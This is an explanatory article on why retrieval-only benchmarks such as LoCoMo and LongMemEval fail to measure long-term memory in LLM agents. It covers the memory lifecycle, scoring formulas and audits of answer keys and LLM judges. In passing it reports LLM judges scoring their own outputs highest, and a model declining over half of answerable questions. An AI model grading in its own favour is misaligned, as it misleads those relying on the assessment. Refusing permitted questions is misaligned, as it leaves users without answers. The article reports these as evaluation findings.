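# Why retrieval-only tests fail to measure long-term memory in LLM agents, and how end-to-end evaluation differs

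## How an LLM agent stores and uses memories

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it carry out tasks such as searching the web, editing files or booking a table. Some agents assist the same person over weeks or months. These agents need long-term memory, so that what a user says in one conversation can affect what the agent does in a later one. The model cannot provide this alone, so a separate component, the memory system, stores information from past conversations and supplies some of it to the model later. In most tests of memory systems, including the benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval, an agent answers questions about a long history of conversations and its answers are scored. Researchers disagree about whether a good score shows that the memory works, because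 they have different views of what a memory system has to do.

### Why the model keeps nothing

Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial on the company's Claude models, distinguishes two sources that an LLM draws on when it writes. The first is the knowledge that training built into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The second is the context, which is the text the model receives with the current request. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends.

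Even within one conversation, the model depends on other software for continuity. Anthropic's documentation, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude as stateless, meaning that the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. A newer option, in beta, lets the interface hold the conversation between requests, so the application sends only what is new. This stored thread expires five minutes after its last request and is deleted within an hour of its last use, so it carries nothing from one month to the next. One continuous conversation or task is called a *session*. After a session ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless a memory system has stored it.

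A model can also consider only a limited amount of text at one time, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to the company's tutorial, the limit for its current flagship models is a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Few people type that much to an assistant, but the window also has to hold the replies, the application's instructions and whatever the agent looks up. When a conversation nears the limit, an application can use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original.

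Windows this large let a developer send the user's entire history with every request instead of using a memory system. This leaves nothing out of the input, but a longer window only adds capacity. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Learning to Remember*, reserve the word memory for systems that choose which information to keep and in what form, revise it as things change, settle contradictions and delete what should not be kept. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, describe memory as a compressed version of the past that an agent builds piece by piece, keeping some details, dropping others and sometimes adding inferences.

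A context window does none of this. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a window holds two contradictory statements from different months, nothing in the raw text marks the earlier one as superseded. A capable model may well work out from their order which one holds, but it has to do so again with every request, and in a growing amount of text. Anthropic's documentation cautions that more context is not automatically better.

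### Kinds of memory system

The simplest design is the one just described, which puts the full history in the prompt (the text given to the model). In the version Hu and colleagues tested, the agent appends each new piece of text until the context window is full, then drops the oldest pieces first. When the entire history fits, researchers use this design as a point of comparison called the full-context baseline.

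A second design stores old conversations outside the model and searches them when a request arrives. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search often relies on embeddings: a neural network converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system converts the new request in the same way and compares its vector *q* with each stored vector *m* by their cosine similarity,

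cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖),

which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The passages with the highest values go into the prompt. This number measures likeness of meaning and takes no account of whether a passage is still true.

Other systems store extracted facts. After a session, an LLM picks out what seems important about the user and saves it as short entries or as fields in a profile. Mem0 is an example. Hao and colleagues class it among the systems that treat memory as a managed store, with explicit operations for creating, changing and deleting entries.

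The fourth design stores rewritten summaries. *AgentMemBench* (2026), a comparison of memory strategies, describes systems that periodically condense older turns of conversation into a shorter text, including DialoCML, which keeps a running summary of the user's persona and revises it after every session.

Products combine these designs. OpenAI's memory feature, as Hu and colleagues described it in 2025, paired a record of stated preferences with retrieval from earlier conversations. Writing memories into the model's weights is still mostly confined to research, and it is difficult to remove one memory stored this way without affecting others.

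### The five stages of the memory lifecycle

The memory lifecycle has five stages between a user's remark and its effect on a later task: writing, consolidation, updating, retrieval and utilisation. An invented user can show what each involves. In January she asks an assistant for lunch ideas and says she eats fish. In March she says she has become vegetarian. In May, while planning a train journey, she mentions her partner's nut allergy. In June she asks the assistant to plan the week's dinners at home, without mentioning her diet or her partner.

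*Writing* means deciding what in a session is worth keeping and storing it. The January and March sessions are easy, because a statement about what someone eats is an obvious candidate. The May session is harder, because the allergy comes up in a conversation about trains, belongs to someone other than the user and has little bearing on the current task. The system has to store it without knowing that a dinner request will follow. It should also record whose allergy it is and when the user mentioned it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, note that systems typically attach timestamps, names and similar labels during writing. The most obvious failure is omission. If the system saves the user's preferred departure time but not the allergy, and nobody has kept the original conversation, no later stage can recover it.

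*Consolidation* combines information from several sessions into a more general or compact memory. From the March and May sessions, the system might form one note saying that meals at home should be vegetarian for her and nut-free for her partner. For a dinner request, that note is easier to use than two remarks from separate conversations. However, *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) notes that merging can lose details, temporal order or conditions that later tasks need. A note that reads "vegetarian, nut allergy" no longer shows whose allergy it is, and one that reads "has dietary restrictions" is nearly useless for planning a meal. A system can guard against such losses by keeping the original episodes as well as anything derived from them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) recommends retaining episodes as the more robust default for current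 models.

*Updating* means replacing, correcting or deleting a memory when the facts or the user's wishes change. In March the system has to connect the new statement with the January entry and either overwrite "eats fish" or mark it as ended. If it only adds a second entry, the store holds both, and the system may later retrieve the old one. Indirect consequences are easier to miss. If the system had noted in February that she usually ate salmon for dinner on Fridays, her becoming vegetarian would make that entry obsolete too, even though she never explicitly withdrew it. In tests with *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark built on data that change over time, memory systems updated their entries after 82.4 per cent of explicit changes and 41.1 per cent of implicit ones.

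Updating also includes forgetting. When a user asks for a deletion, the system can let the deleted item leak into later answers or remove unrelated memories along with it. Many systems also prune memories without being asked. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists age, infrequent access and low informational value as criteria for pruning. An allergy mentioned once in May and not needed since could be pruned for infrequent access.

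*Retrieval* means selecting stored items for the task at hand and giving them to the model. In June, the agent needs to retrieve the vegetarian diet and the allergy. An embedding search for "dinners" will probably rank both of her statements about what she eats near the top, including the outdated one, but it may miss the allergy if that is mentioned in a passage about trains. Returning more passages helps only up to a point, since Huang and colleagues report that excess material introduces noise. *WorldMemArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act over many sessions, applies a stricter standard to retrieval: evidence must be relevant to the decision as well as similar in meaning to the request.

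*Utilisation* is the effect of a retrieved memory on what the agent says or does. If both items are in the prompt, the June plan should contain no meat or fish, and no nuts in any dish the partner will share. The agent could also reasonably ask whether the partner will be eating. Utilisation would fail if the model suggested walnut pesto for Wednesday with the allergy in its prompt, even though it might have named the allergy correctly if she had asked directly.

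The stages can repeat, and their order can vary. Writing, consolidation and updating can happen after every session, and retrieval and utilisation with every request. Some systems may lack some of these stages. For example, an agent that receives the full history never consolidates or corrects the record beforehand, so the model must do all of that work when it answers.

### Other divisions of the lifecycle

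Authors agree about the process more than about where to cut it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryCD*, a benchmark of personalisation, also count five stages, and compare systems by how they store, compress, update, retrieve and forget information. Huang and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with that work, list nearly the same five as operations. Some of the other schemes are coarser and some finer. Roughly, the terms correspond as follows:

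| Stage | Huang and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | *WorldMemArena* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Storage and index | Construction | Remember | Observe and write |
| Consolidation | Compression and summarization | Consolidation and forgetting | Reflect | Update and consolidate |
| Updating | Update and refresh; forgetting and retention | Management; consolidation and forgetting | Update; forget | Update and consolidate |
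| Retrieval | Loading and retrieval | Retrieval | – | Retrieve for decision |
| Utilisation | – | – | – | Use and act |

It makes little practical difference whether forgetting counts as a separate stage, because forgetting and correction both change what the store contains. The empty cells in the last row matter more. Han and colleagues ask whether memory improves later behaviour, but they place that question under evaluation and governance rather than under the handling of the memory itself. In a scheme that ends at retrieval, every stage of the walnut pesto example succeeded, so the failure doesn't belong to any stage. Separating utilisation from retrieval gives a stage where that failure can be recorded.

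### LLM judges

A program can score an agent's answer to "What diet does the user follow?" by comparing it with the word "vegetarian". The dinner plan has no such answer key, because many different plans would be acceptable. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the request, the agent's response and a criterion or reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. For the dinner plan, the criterion is no meat or fish, and no nuts in shared dishes. An LLM judge is also useful for short factual answers, because it can accept correct answers in unexpected wording.

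LLM judges have biases. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro write titles for product reviews, then score all the titles from 1 to 10 against those written by the real reviewers. Each judge gave its highest average score to its own titles. For example, GPT-5's titles received 5.9 from GPT-5 and 5.1 from Gemini. Scores for the same input could also vary between runs. Averaging the three judges' scores ranked the models in the same order as two automatic measures of word overlap with the reviewers' own text. This suggests that a mixed panel can offset the bias at extra cost, but a ranking of only three models is weak evidence.

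## What retrieval-only tests ask

An agent can pass a retrieval-only test by locating a stated fact in its history. Some of these tests score the passages the memory system finds, and others score a short answer that depends on one or two stated facts. The two scores are easy to confuse because both are percentages and developers often report them for the same benchmark.

### Scoring the retrieved passages

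To score passages, the makers of a test first label the evidence for each question, meaning the sessions or turns that contain what the answer needs. The memory system returns stored items in order of relevance, and the evaluator checks how much of the evidence is among the first *k*. If *E* is the set of evidence items and *T*ₖ the set of the first *k* items returned, then

Recall@*k* = |*E* ∩ *T*ₖ| / |*E*|.

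Suppose the question is what to avoid when cooking for the invented user and her partner. The evidence is in two sessions: in March she said she had become vegetarian, and in May she mentioned the nut allergy. If the March session is second in the list and the May session is eighth, Recall@5 is 1/2 and Recall@10 is 1. The January session, in which she said she eats fish, could come first without changing either figure, because Recall@*k* measures only how much of the evidence is among the first *k* results. Some developers report a looser variant, recall_any@*k*, which counts a question as a success if at least one evidence item is among the first *k*. By that measure, the list succeeds at *k* = 5 even though the session mentioning the allergy is not in the first five.

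Recall@*k* needs no LLM judge, so it costs little to run and is repeatable, and it isolates one stage of the lifecycle. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to compare ways of indexing stored conversations, and found that adding extracted facts about the user to the index raised recall by 9.4 per cent on average and final-answer accuracy by 5.4 per cent. However, the measure requires a system that exposes what it retrieved, which many commercial assistants do not. It also works poorly for systems that merge sessions into new notes, because no stored item then corresponds to the labelled turn.

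### Scoring a short answer

The alternative is to give the agent the whole history, ask a question such as "What diet does the user follow?" and grade the reply. This runs every stage of the system, so a failure at any of them can produce a wrong answer. Most stages may still have little to do, however. The question names the fact it is about, which provides good search terms. A system that stores every session word for word doesn't need to select what to keep. When one or two sessions hold all the evidence, there is little to consolidate, and utilisation amounts to repeating the fact.

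The simplest test of this kind is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023 and which involves no memory system. The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and asks the model for it. By varying the length of the document and the position of the statement, the tester can find where in its context window a model overlooks things. LoCoMo and LongMemEval both replace the document with conversations, and LongMemEval explicitly follows Kamradt's design.

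### LoCoMo

Maharana and colleagues published LoCoMo in 2024. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) summarises how they built it. Two LLM-driven speakers each receive a persona, and a graph of dated events determines what happens in their lives. The speakers talk over many sessions and sometimes share images. Human annotators then check that the dialogue stays consistent over time and matches the event graph.

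The dataset in current use has ten conversations. According to *AMA* (2026), they average 27.2 sessions and about 16,600 tokens. Some papers, including *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), describe 50 conversations averaging about 9,200 tokens, but these figures appear to come from an earlier version. By either count, the average conversation fills less than 2 per cent of a million-token context window.

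*LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports 1,986 questions. More than half of the questions that most papers use are single-hop, which means they can be answered from one stored fact. Multi-hop questions combine facts from several places, temporal questions concern dates and order, and open-domain questions also need general knowledge. One open-domain question is "What might John's degree be in?", and the answer key lists "Political science, Public administration, Public affairs".

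The fifth category, adversarial, contains 446 questions that the agent should recognise as unanswerable from the conversation. Most papers leave them out. *SAGE* (2026) does so because the dataset has no reference answers for them and because they test abstention rather than the quality of what the system wrote to memory. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) adds that most of the systems it compares do not support such questions. The missing answers can also corrupt a score without anyone noticing. AutoMem, the developer of a memory system, found that its grading program had been comparing replies with an empty string, which always counted as a match, so the system scored 100 per cent on the category.

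Dropping these questions makes grading easier, but it removes the part of LoCoMo that penalises an agent for inventing a memory. Papers also tend to omit two other tasks that *AMA* describes, in which the agent summarises the events in the speakers' lives or continues a conversation that includes images. The summarisation task draws on the whole history, so it requires more consolidation than most of the questions do.

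LoCoMo originally scored answers by word overlap, using a measure called F1. If *P* is the share of the words in the reply that also occur in the reference answer, and *R* the share of the words in the reference that occur in the reply, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

With "vegetarian" as the reference, the reply "The user has been vegetarian since March" is correct, but its F1 is 0.25 because *P* = 1/7 and *R* = 1. This explains why scores on the same benchmark can look so different. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.28 across two memory systems and three language models from 2026, while papers that use an LLM judge on LoCoMo report scores above 90 per cent.

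### LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues designed LongMemEval around a user talking to an assistant, because earlier benchmarks such as LoCoMo mostly used conversations between two people. They began with 164 user attributes, such as commuting, pets and cooking. For each attribute, an LLM wrote a paragraph about an imaginary user's life and proposed questions with answers. Experts rejected or rewrote most of these questions and kept about one in twenty, which left 500.

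The experts then broke each answer down into evidence statements, and two LLMs generated a conversation around each statement, with the simulated user instructed to reveal the fact indirectly. For example, the user might ask for help with car insurance and mention in passing that he has bought a car. People edited roughly 70 per cent of these conversations. Finally, a program shuffled the evidence sessions into a history of unrelated ones, half simulated and half from public collections of chats with AI models. Each history has about 115,000 tokens in LongMemEval-S, and 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens in LongMemEval-M.

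The table gives the number of questions of each type. The counts for LoCoMo's four answerable categories come from *AMA*. The LongMemEval counts come from *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Zhou and Han, 2025), which used 470 of the 500 questions. LongMemEval has 30 abstention questions, the same number that the paper left out.

| Benchmark | Question type | Questions |
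|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Single-hop | 841 |
| | Temporal | 321 |
| | Multi-hop | 282 |
| | Open-domain | 96 |
| | Adversarial | 446 |
| LongMemEval | Temporal reasoning | 127 |
| | Multi-session | 121 |
| | Knowledge update | 72 |
| | Single session, fact from the user | 64 |
| | Single session, fact from the assistant | 56 |
| | Single session, preference | 30 |
| | Abstention | 30 |

Several of these types require more than finding a fact. Knowledge-update questions are about something that has changed, such as the user's diet, and the agent has to give the current value. Abstention questions contain a false premise, and the agent should say that it doesn't know. For preference questions, the agent has to write a personalised response, which a judge compares with a description of what a good response would use. Time references are also difficult. Wu and colleagues give the example "Which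 restaurant did you recommend last weekend?", where similarity of meaning alone cannot identify the right conversation.

GPT-4o grades each answer yes or no, with separate instructions for some question types. It agreed with human experts at least 90 per cent of the time on every question type and about 97 per cent overall. Some of the instructions are lenient. A count of days may be off by one, and a reply to a knowledge-update question may mention the old value as long as it gives the new one as its answer. This is fair to an agent that explains what changed, but the grade doesn't measure whether the old value is still stored and being retrieved.

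The benchmark has exposed failures in writing and consolidating memories. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people type histories of three to six sessions into two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, and then ask 97 of the benchmark's questions. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 57.7 per cent correctly, compared with 91.8 per cent when GPT-4o received the same histories in its prompt. ChatGPT usually recorded the relevant fact but often altered it later while condensing its memories, whereas Coze often failed to record it at all. A short-answer test can therefore detect a faulty memory system, but Wu and colleagues had to inspect the stored memories to find which stage had failed.

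### How much history a question needs

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, counted how many earlier sessions each question depends on. They found that 94 per cent of LoCoMo's questions and 85 per cent of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two. They also counted the updates and deletions that occur before a question. Their figures for five existing benchmarks are as follows:

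| Benchmark | Sessions needed, average | Sessions needed, maximum | Updates, average | Updates, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MemDaily | 3.3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| LoCoMo | 1.3 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| LongMemEval | 1.9 | 6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| PersonaMem | 1.3 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |

Uddin and colleagues made the count to motivate their own benchmark, Memora, in which questions about a three-month history need 28.4 sessions on average. Their figure of two sessions for LongMemEval is compatible with Wu and colleagues' statement that most of its questions need more than one. The figure of 2.0 updates for LongMemEval is presumably an average over only the knowledge-update questions, not all 500, since most question types involve no change to a fact.

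The count shows that these benchmarks seldom require a system to develop an understanding of someone from many conversations, or to follow a fact through repeated revisions. An agent that keeps the original sessions and searches them well can answer most of the questions without consolidating anything. A question that needs only one session can still be hard, because the agent may have to find that session among 500 and the user may have mentioned the fact only in passing.

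### Scores and baselines

CortexDB, a vendor of memory software, reported a score of 93.8 per cent (469 of 500 questions) on LongMemEval-S in May 2026. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* lists 91.4 per cent for the company's own system, Hindsight. On LoCoMo, *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that the memory system Mem0 scored 68.4 per cent in 2025, running on GPT-4o-mini, and 91.6 per cent in its later production version. It also quotes results from LoCoMo's first release, in which GPT-4-turbo scored 32.1 per cent, the best search-based system 41.4 per cent and people 87.9 per cent. These first-release figures are F1 scores, so Mem0's result does not show that it has overtaken people.

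Full-context baselines on LongMemEval-S were much lower in 2024. GPT-4o answered 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly with the entire history in its prompt, and 64.0 per cent when it first took notes on the relevant parts. When it took notes but was given only the evidence sessions, so that no retrieval was needed, it scored 92.4 per cent, about the same as the best memory systems of 2026.

Simple search was already a strong baseline. Mistral-Nemo, a small model that Wu and colleagues also tested, answered 16.2 per cent of the questions correctly from the full history and 64.0 per cent when an embedding search selected the relevant exchanges. On the far longer histories of LongMemEval-M, GPT-4o with a plain search over whole sessions reached 67.0 per cent. Zhou and Han rewrote each session as short, self-contained statements about events, searched them by embedding and had an LLM discard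 irrelevant results. This method matched or surpassed more elaborate memory systems on both benchmarks, and adding a graph of connections between the statements did not always improve the results.

The 2024 full-context figures cannot be applied to current models. Penfield Labs (2026) points out in *We audited LoCoMo* that a history of 115,000 tokens nearly fills GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, whereas newer models can take in the whole of LongMemEval-S with room to spare. Penfield Labs concludes that it tests context windows rather than memory. That conclusion is too strong for the benchmark as a whole, since LongMemEval-M exceeds even a million-token window. Most papers report the S version, though, and those results need a full-context baseline with the same model. In one such comparison, which Penfield Labs quotes from the developer Mastra, GPT-4o scored 60.2 per cent with the full history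 and 84.2 per cent with Mastra's memory system. A newer benchmark, BEAM, uses longer histories instead. Its 100 conversations run to as many as 10 million tokens, and its paper, *Beyond a Million Tokens*, criticises earlier benchmarks for testing only simple recall.

Some published comparisons mix retrieval scores with answer accuracy. MemPalace, another memory system, advertised a recall_any@5 of 96.6 per cent on LongMemEval beside its competitors' answer accuracy. Vectorize, one of those competitors, objected that finding the right document is easier than answering the question. In one of Wu and colleagues' configurations, Recall@10 was 86.2 per cent, but GPT-4o answered only 70.0 per cent of the questions correctly. Recall is not always the higher figure, though Vectorize states that it is. When Wu and colleagues searched single exchanges instead of whole sessions, Recall@5 was 58.2 per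 cent and accuracy 61.5 per cent, perhaps because part of the evidence was sometimes enough. Recall also depends heavily on *k*. A LoCoMo conversation has about 27 sessions, so a system with *k* set to 50 will return them all and have perfect recall, however poor its search is.

### Errors in the answer key and the grading

Penfield Labs checked the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that most papers use and found 99 wrong reference answers, or 6.4 per cent. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only the words "this beauty" and a caption describing a red sports car. The car's model name appears in a search string for finding a stock photo, which no memory system receives. In another, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives Sunday's date. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that answered every question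 correctly would score about 93.6 per cent.

A separate audit found nearly the same error rate. For *LazyMem* (2026), three expert annotators reviewed the grading of 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 with wrong reference answers, about 6 per cent. Developers whose systems lost marks have made similar complaints. Zep, which sells a memory system, cites a question about when someone went camping, though the person camped in both July and August. *Mnemosyne* (2025) describes a system that lost the mark for answering "Mechanical Engineering" to the question about John's degree, although its developers argue that the conversation supports that answer. Developers have an interest in making such complaints, but a question about what someone's degree *might* be can have several reasonable answers, and a single reference answer cannot cover them all.

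The grading adds errors of its own. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions, keeping to the right topic but missing the specific details, and gave them to GPT-4o-mini with the grading instructions from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.8 per cent of them. It did much better with specific mistakes such as a wrong name or date, and caught about 89 per cent. The effect on a system's score depends on what kind of mistakes the system makes. If it truly answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the judge accepts a share *f* of its wrong answers, the reported score is roughly

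*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

A system with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would score about 93 per cent if all its wrong answers were vague, and about 82 per cent if they were all specific. A system that finds the right conversation but has lost the details is likely to give vague answers on the right topic.

Judges can also be too strict. The annotators for *LazyMem* found that all the judge's mistakes about that system on LoCoMo were too harsh, for example when a correct answer included a caution that no exact date was given. They found no mistakes about it on LongMemEval. For *A-TMA* (2026), a person regraded 50 LoCoMo answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and agreed with the LLM judge on 72 per cent. A wider sample also included answers from a second benchmark, and most of the disagreements in it were about partial credit. When correct and partially correct were counted as one grade,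 agreement across the wider sample rose to 93 per cent.

### Interpreting a near-ceiling score

A score of 93.8 per cent on LongMemEval-S is good evidence that a system can take in about 50 sessions, retain facts mentioned in passing and recall them when asked directly. ChatGPT could not do this reliably in 2024 with a tenth as much text. An agent that fails such a test is unlikely to do anything harder, so the test is still useful for catching broken systems.

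It is much less useful for ranking good systems. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for CortexDB's result is 1.1 percentage points. Its 2.4-point lead over Hindsight could therefore be due to chance. The uncertainty is greater in smaller categories. A score of 70 per cent on LoCoMo's 96 open-domain questions has a margin of about 9 points either way, and the questions come from only ten conversations, so they are not fully independent. In *Proposal*, a follow-up to the audit, Penfield found that 56 per cent of the comparisons between systems within single LoCoMo categories were indistinguishable from noise. Developers also use different models and prompts to produce the answers, so even a clear difference may not come from the memory system.

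On LoCoMo, a score above 93.6 per cent means that the system has agreed with some of the wrong reference answers or the judge has accepted replies that contradict them. LongMemEval has 30 preference questions, which are the closest either benchmark's question set comes to personalisation. A system could fail all 30, answer everything else correctly and still score 94 per cent overall.

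## The argument that a retrieval score cannot stand for memory

Several research groups argue that no score on a retrieval-only test, however high, can establish that an agent's memory works for its user. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Memory is useful to a user only if every stage of the lifecycle works.
2. Retrieval-only tests put real demands on one stage, retrieval.
3. Performance at the other stages can vary while the retrieval score stays the same.
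4. Therefore, a retrieval score does not establish that the memory works for a user.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the personalisation benchmark MemoryCD, come closest to stating the full argument. They object that most benchmarks treat memory as a narrow retrieval problem, where the agent must find one fact in a long input. They attribute this to the data, because simulated users supply no real reactions by which to judge the stages of memory other than retrieval. They point to A/B testing as a better model, in which a company tries two versions of a product on live users because the comparison directly reflects how satisfied people are.

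In presenting Memora, Uddin and colleagues emphasize consolidation and change. They argue that asking for isolated facts assumes that stored information stays valid. A scorer that checks only whether the right fact appears in the reply also gives full marks when the agent relied on a withdrawn fact as well.

In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that remembering and acting are inseparable in agents that carry out tasks, because an agent's actions produce feedback that changes its memory, which then affects what it does next. Questions about a fixed transcript leave out this loop. Agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo did poorly on their benchmark, MemoryArena.

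### Success as a product of probabilities

Suppose a task depends on one fact about the user. Let *S* be the event that the system stored the fact, *C* that the stored version is current when the task arrives, *R* that retrieval puts it in the prompt, and *U* that the model uses it correctly. The chance that all four happen is

P(success) = P(*S*) × P(*C* | *S*) × P(*R* | *S*, *C*) × P(*U* | *S*, *C*, *R*),

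where each factor is the chance that one step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Consolidation has no factor of its own. If merging two notes loses the allergy, the error lowers the first factor, and if it leaves a note too vague to act on, it lowers the last.

Two invented systems show how much a retrieval score can leave out:

| | Stored | Current if stored | Retrieved if current | Used if retrieved | All four |
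|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

A and B would both score 0.9 on a test of retrieval alone, yet A succeeds three times as often. Perfect retrieval would raise B's success rate only to 26 per cent, whereas using retrieved facts as reliably as A does would raise it to 39 per cent. A's relative advantage grows when a task needs several facts. The dinner plan depends on both the user's diet and her partner's allergy. If success on one fact were independent of success on the other, A would get both right 53 per cent of the time and B 6 per cent.

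An agent can also succeed by luck, since many dinner plans contain no nuts anyway. If *p* is the chance that all four steps succeed and *g* is the chance of a right answer when any step fails, the expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*. On yes-or-no questions, where *g* is about 0.5, A would score 87 per cent and B 62 per cent, so guessing would halve the difference between them.

Luck contributes more on some tests than on others. The usual way to estimate *g* is to run a no-memory baseline. In one such run, reported in *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026), GPT-4o received no conversation and answered only 2.3 per cent of 699 LoCoMo questions correctly. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) checked whether the memories supplied to a model supported its answers. They found no such support for 9 per cent of the answers that earned credit from GPT-5.6-Sol and 25 per cent of those from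 GPT-OSS-120B.

Multiplying four rates measured in separate tests assumes that the steps are independent, which the equation itself does not assume. A fact that the user has repeated many times, for example, is both more likely to be in the store and easier to find there. The equation does treat each step as either a success or a failure, although half the evidence is sometimes enough. It also fixes the order of the steps, whereas an agent that keeps every session verbatim may work out which statement is current only when it answers.

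Juli Huang's *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a simple case that fits the equation well. A small language model, FLAN-T5-large, answered questions about a stream of ten facts while the amount of the stream available to it varied. When the needed fact reached the model, it answered between 70.7 and 74.7 per cent of questions correctly, so accuracy was roughly recall multiplied by a constant. The model rarely guessed correctly without the fact. In the main condition, the fact failed to reach it for 158 of 300 questions, and judging from the figures, it got about five of those right. The study tested only one model and one kind of question, though, and the constant would probably vary more on a task such as planning a dinner.

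### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is too strong. Verbatim storage can work well without a separate consolidation stage if the model combines the stored information when it answers. The argument still holds, because it requires only that a failure outside retrieval can spoil the result.

Premise 2 fits tests that score retrieved passages better than tests that score answers. LongMemEval, which scores answers, exposed faults in how ChatGPT and Coze wrote their memories. An's main experiment measures how much answer scores depend on what the system writes to memory. It held the search method, the answering model and the judge constant and changed only what the system stored. One version kept the conversation verbatim, in 512-character pieces. The other kept only the facts, events and decisions that GPT-4o-mini extracted, each with a short supporting quotation. The verbatim version answered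 43.9 per cent of the LoCoMo questions correctly and the extracted version 28.0 per cent. On LongMemEval-S the scores were 67.4 and 45.4 per cent. Retrieving more of the short extracted entries recovered only one or two points.

Differences of 16 and 22 points show that short-answer tests do require an agent to write to memory, but the requirement is narrow because verbatim storage is enough to meet it.

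Premise 2 may also overstate how well these tests measure retrieval, because their questions usually name the fact they ask about. *MemDerive* reports that Mem0 answered two kinds of question from the same stored memories. An ordinary LoCoMo question asks which futuristic game a speaker, Nate, has played. The harder version asks what Nate could play to relax away from competition. To answer it, the agent has to collect the games he has played, remove those he entered in tournaments, and name what is left. Mem0's accuracy fell from 86.7 per cent on the ordinary questions to 33.3 per cent on the harder ones. The harder questions were answerable, since the same model scored 86.7 per cent on them when it had the whole history.

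In most failures on the full benchmark, the system could state the missing information when asked for it directly but did not retrieve it for the question that depended on it. A retrieval-only test uses direct questions, so it would count these cases as successes.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how retrieval is scored. The 0.9 in the table is the rate of finding facts that are already stored in their current form. A tester could instead measure how many of *all* the needed facts reach the prompt. A would then score 81 per cent and B 43 per cent, which would show the difference in writing and updating.

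Huang showed how writing to memory affects this second measure. The system saw ten facts one at a time, could keep five, and returned three in response to a question. When it kept the five most recent, the store held the needed fact for 46.8 per cent of questions. A search by shared words, a search by embeddings and an ideal search that never missed a stored fact all had a recall of exactly 46.8 per cent. All 319 failures occurred because the system had already discarded the needed fact. In a second version, built from real encyclopedia text, embeddings did beat shared words, but no search method found the needed fact more often than the store held it.

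*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim et al., 2026) found a similar connection in a more realistic setting. The study simulated 20 people using an assistant for at least 15 months and limited each memory system to 200 entries. Some sessions belonged to long projects and others were one-off requests. When the researchers told the systems which sessions to skip, the systems kept more of the important facts, retrieved more of them in their top five results and answered more questions correctly. A retrieval score over the whole history can therefore reflect improvements in what a system stores.

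No form of recall can measure utilisation, because recall is measured before the model replies. It also doesn't penalise retrieving an outdated entry alongside the current one. Premise 3 holds here, and two of the models that Tao and colleagues tested come close to the invented example. They gave each model a correct, human-checked set of memories and measured how much of the evidence it selected. GPT-5.6-Sol found 56.1 per cent and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 55.6 per cent. Each model then had to build its own memories from the conversations, search them and answer questions. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 70.4 per cent correctly and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 29.2 per cent. Accuracy can exceed recall because the full run allowed up to 16 retrieved entries, while the recall figure counted only as many as the evidence contained. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B declined to answer 54 per cent of the questions, all of which had answers.

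### Whether retrieval is the main bottleneck

Retrieval tests have several advantages. If a fact never reaches the prompt, the model can only guess, so low recall over the whole history is conclusive evidence of a failure, though high recall doesn't establish that the memory works. The tests also need much less computation than a full diagnosis. *EvalMem* (2026), a tool that examines storage, retrieval and answering separately, needs about 8.5 model calls and 47,000 input tokens per question. Huang and colleagues note in their survey that retrieval results are also easier to attribute to the memory system, because the tests isolate one stage.

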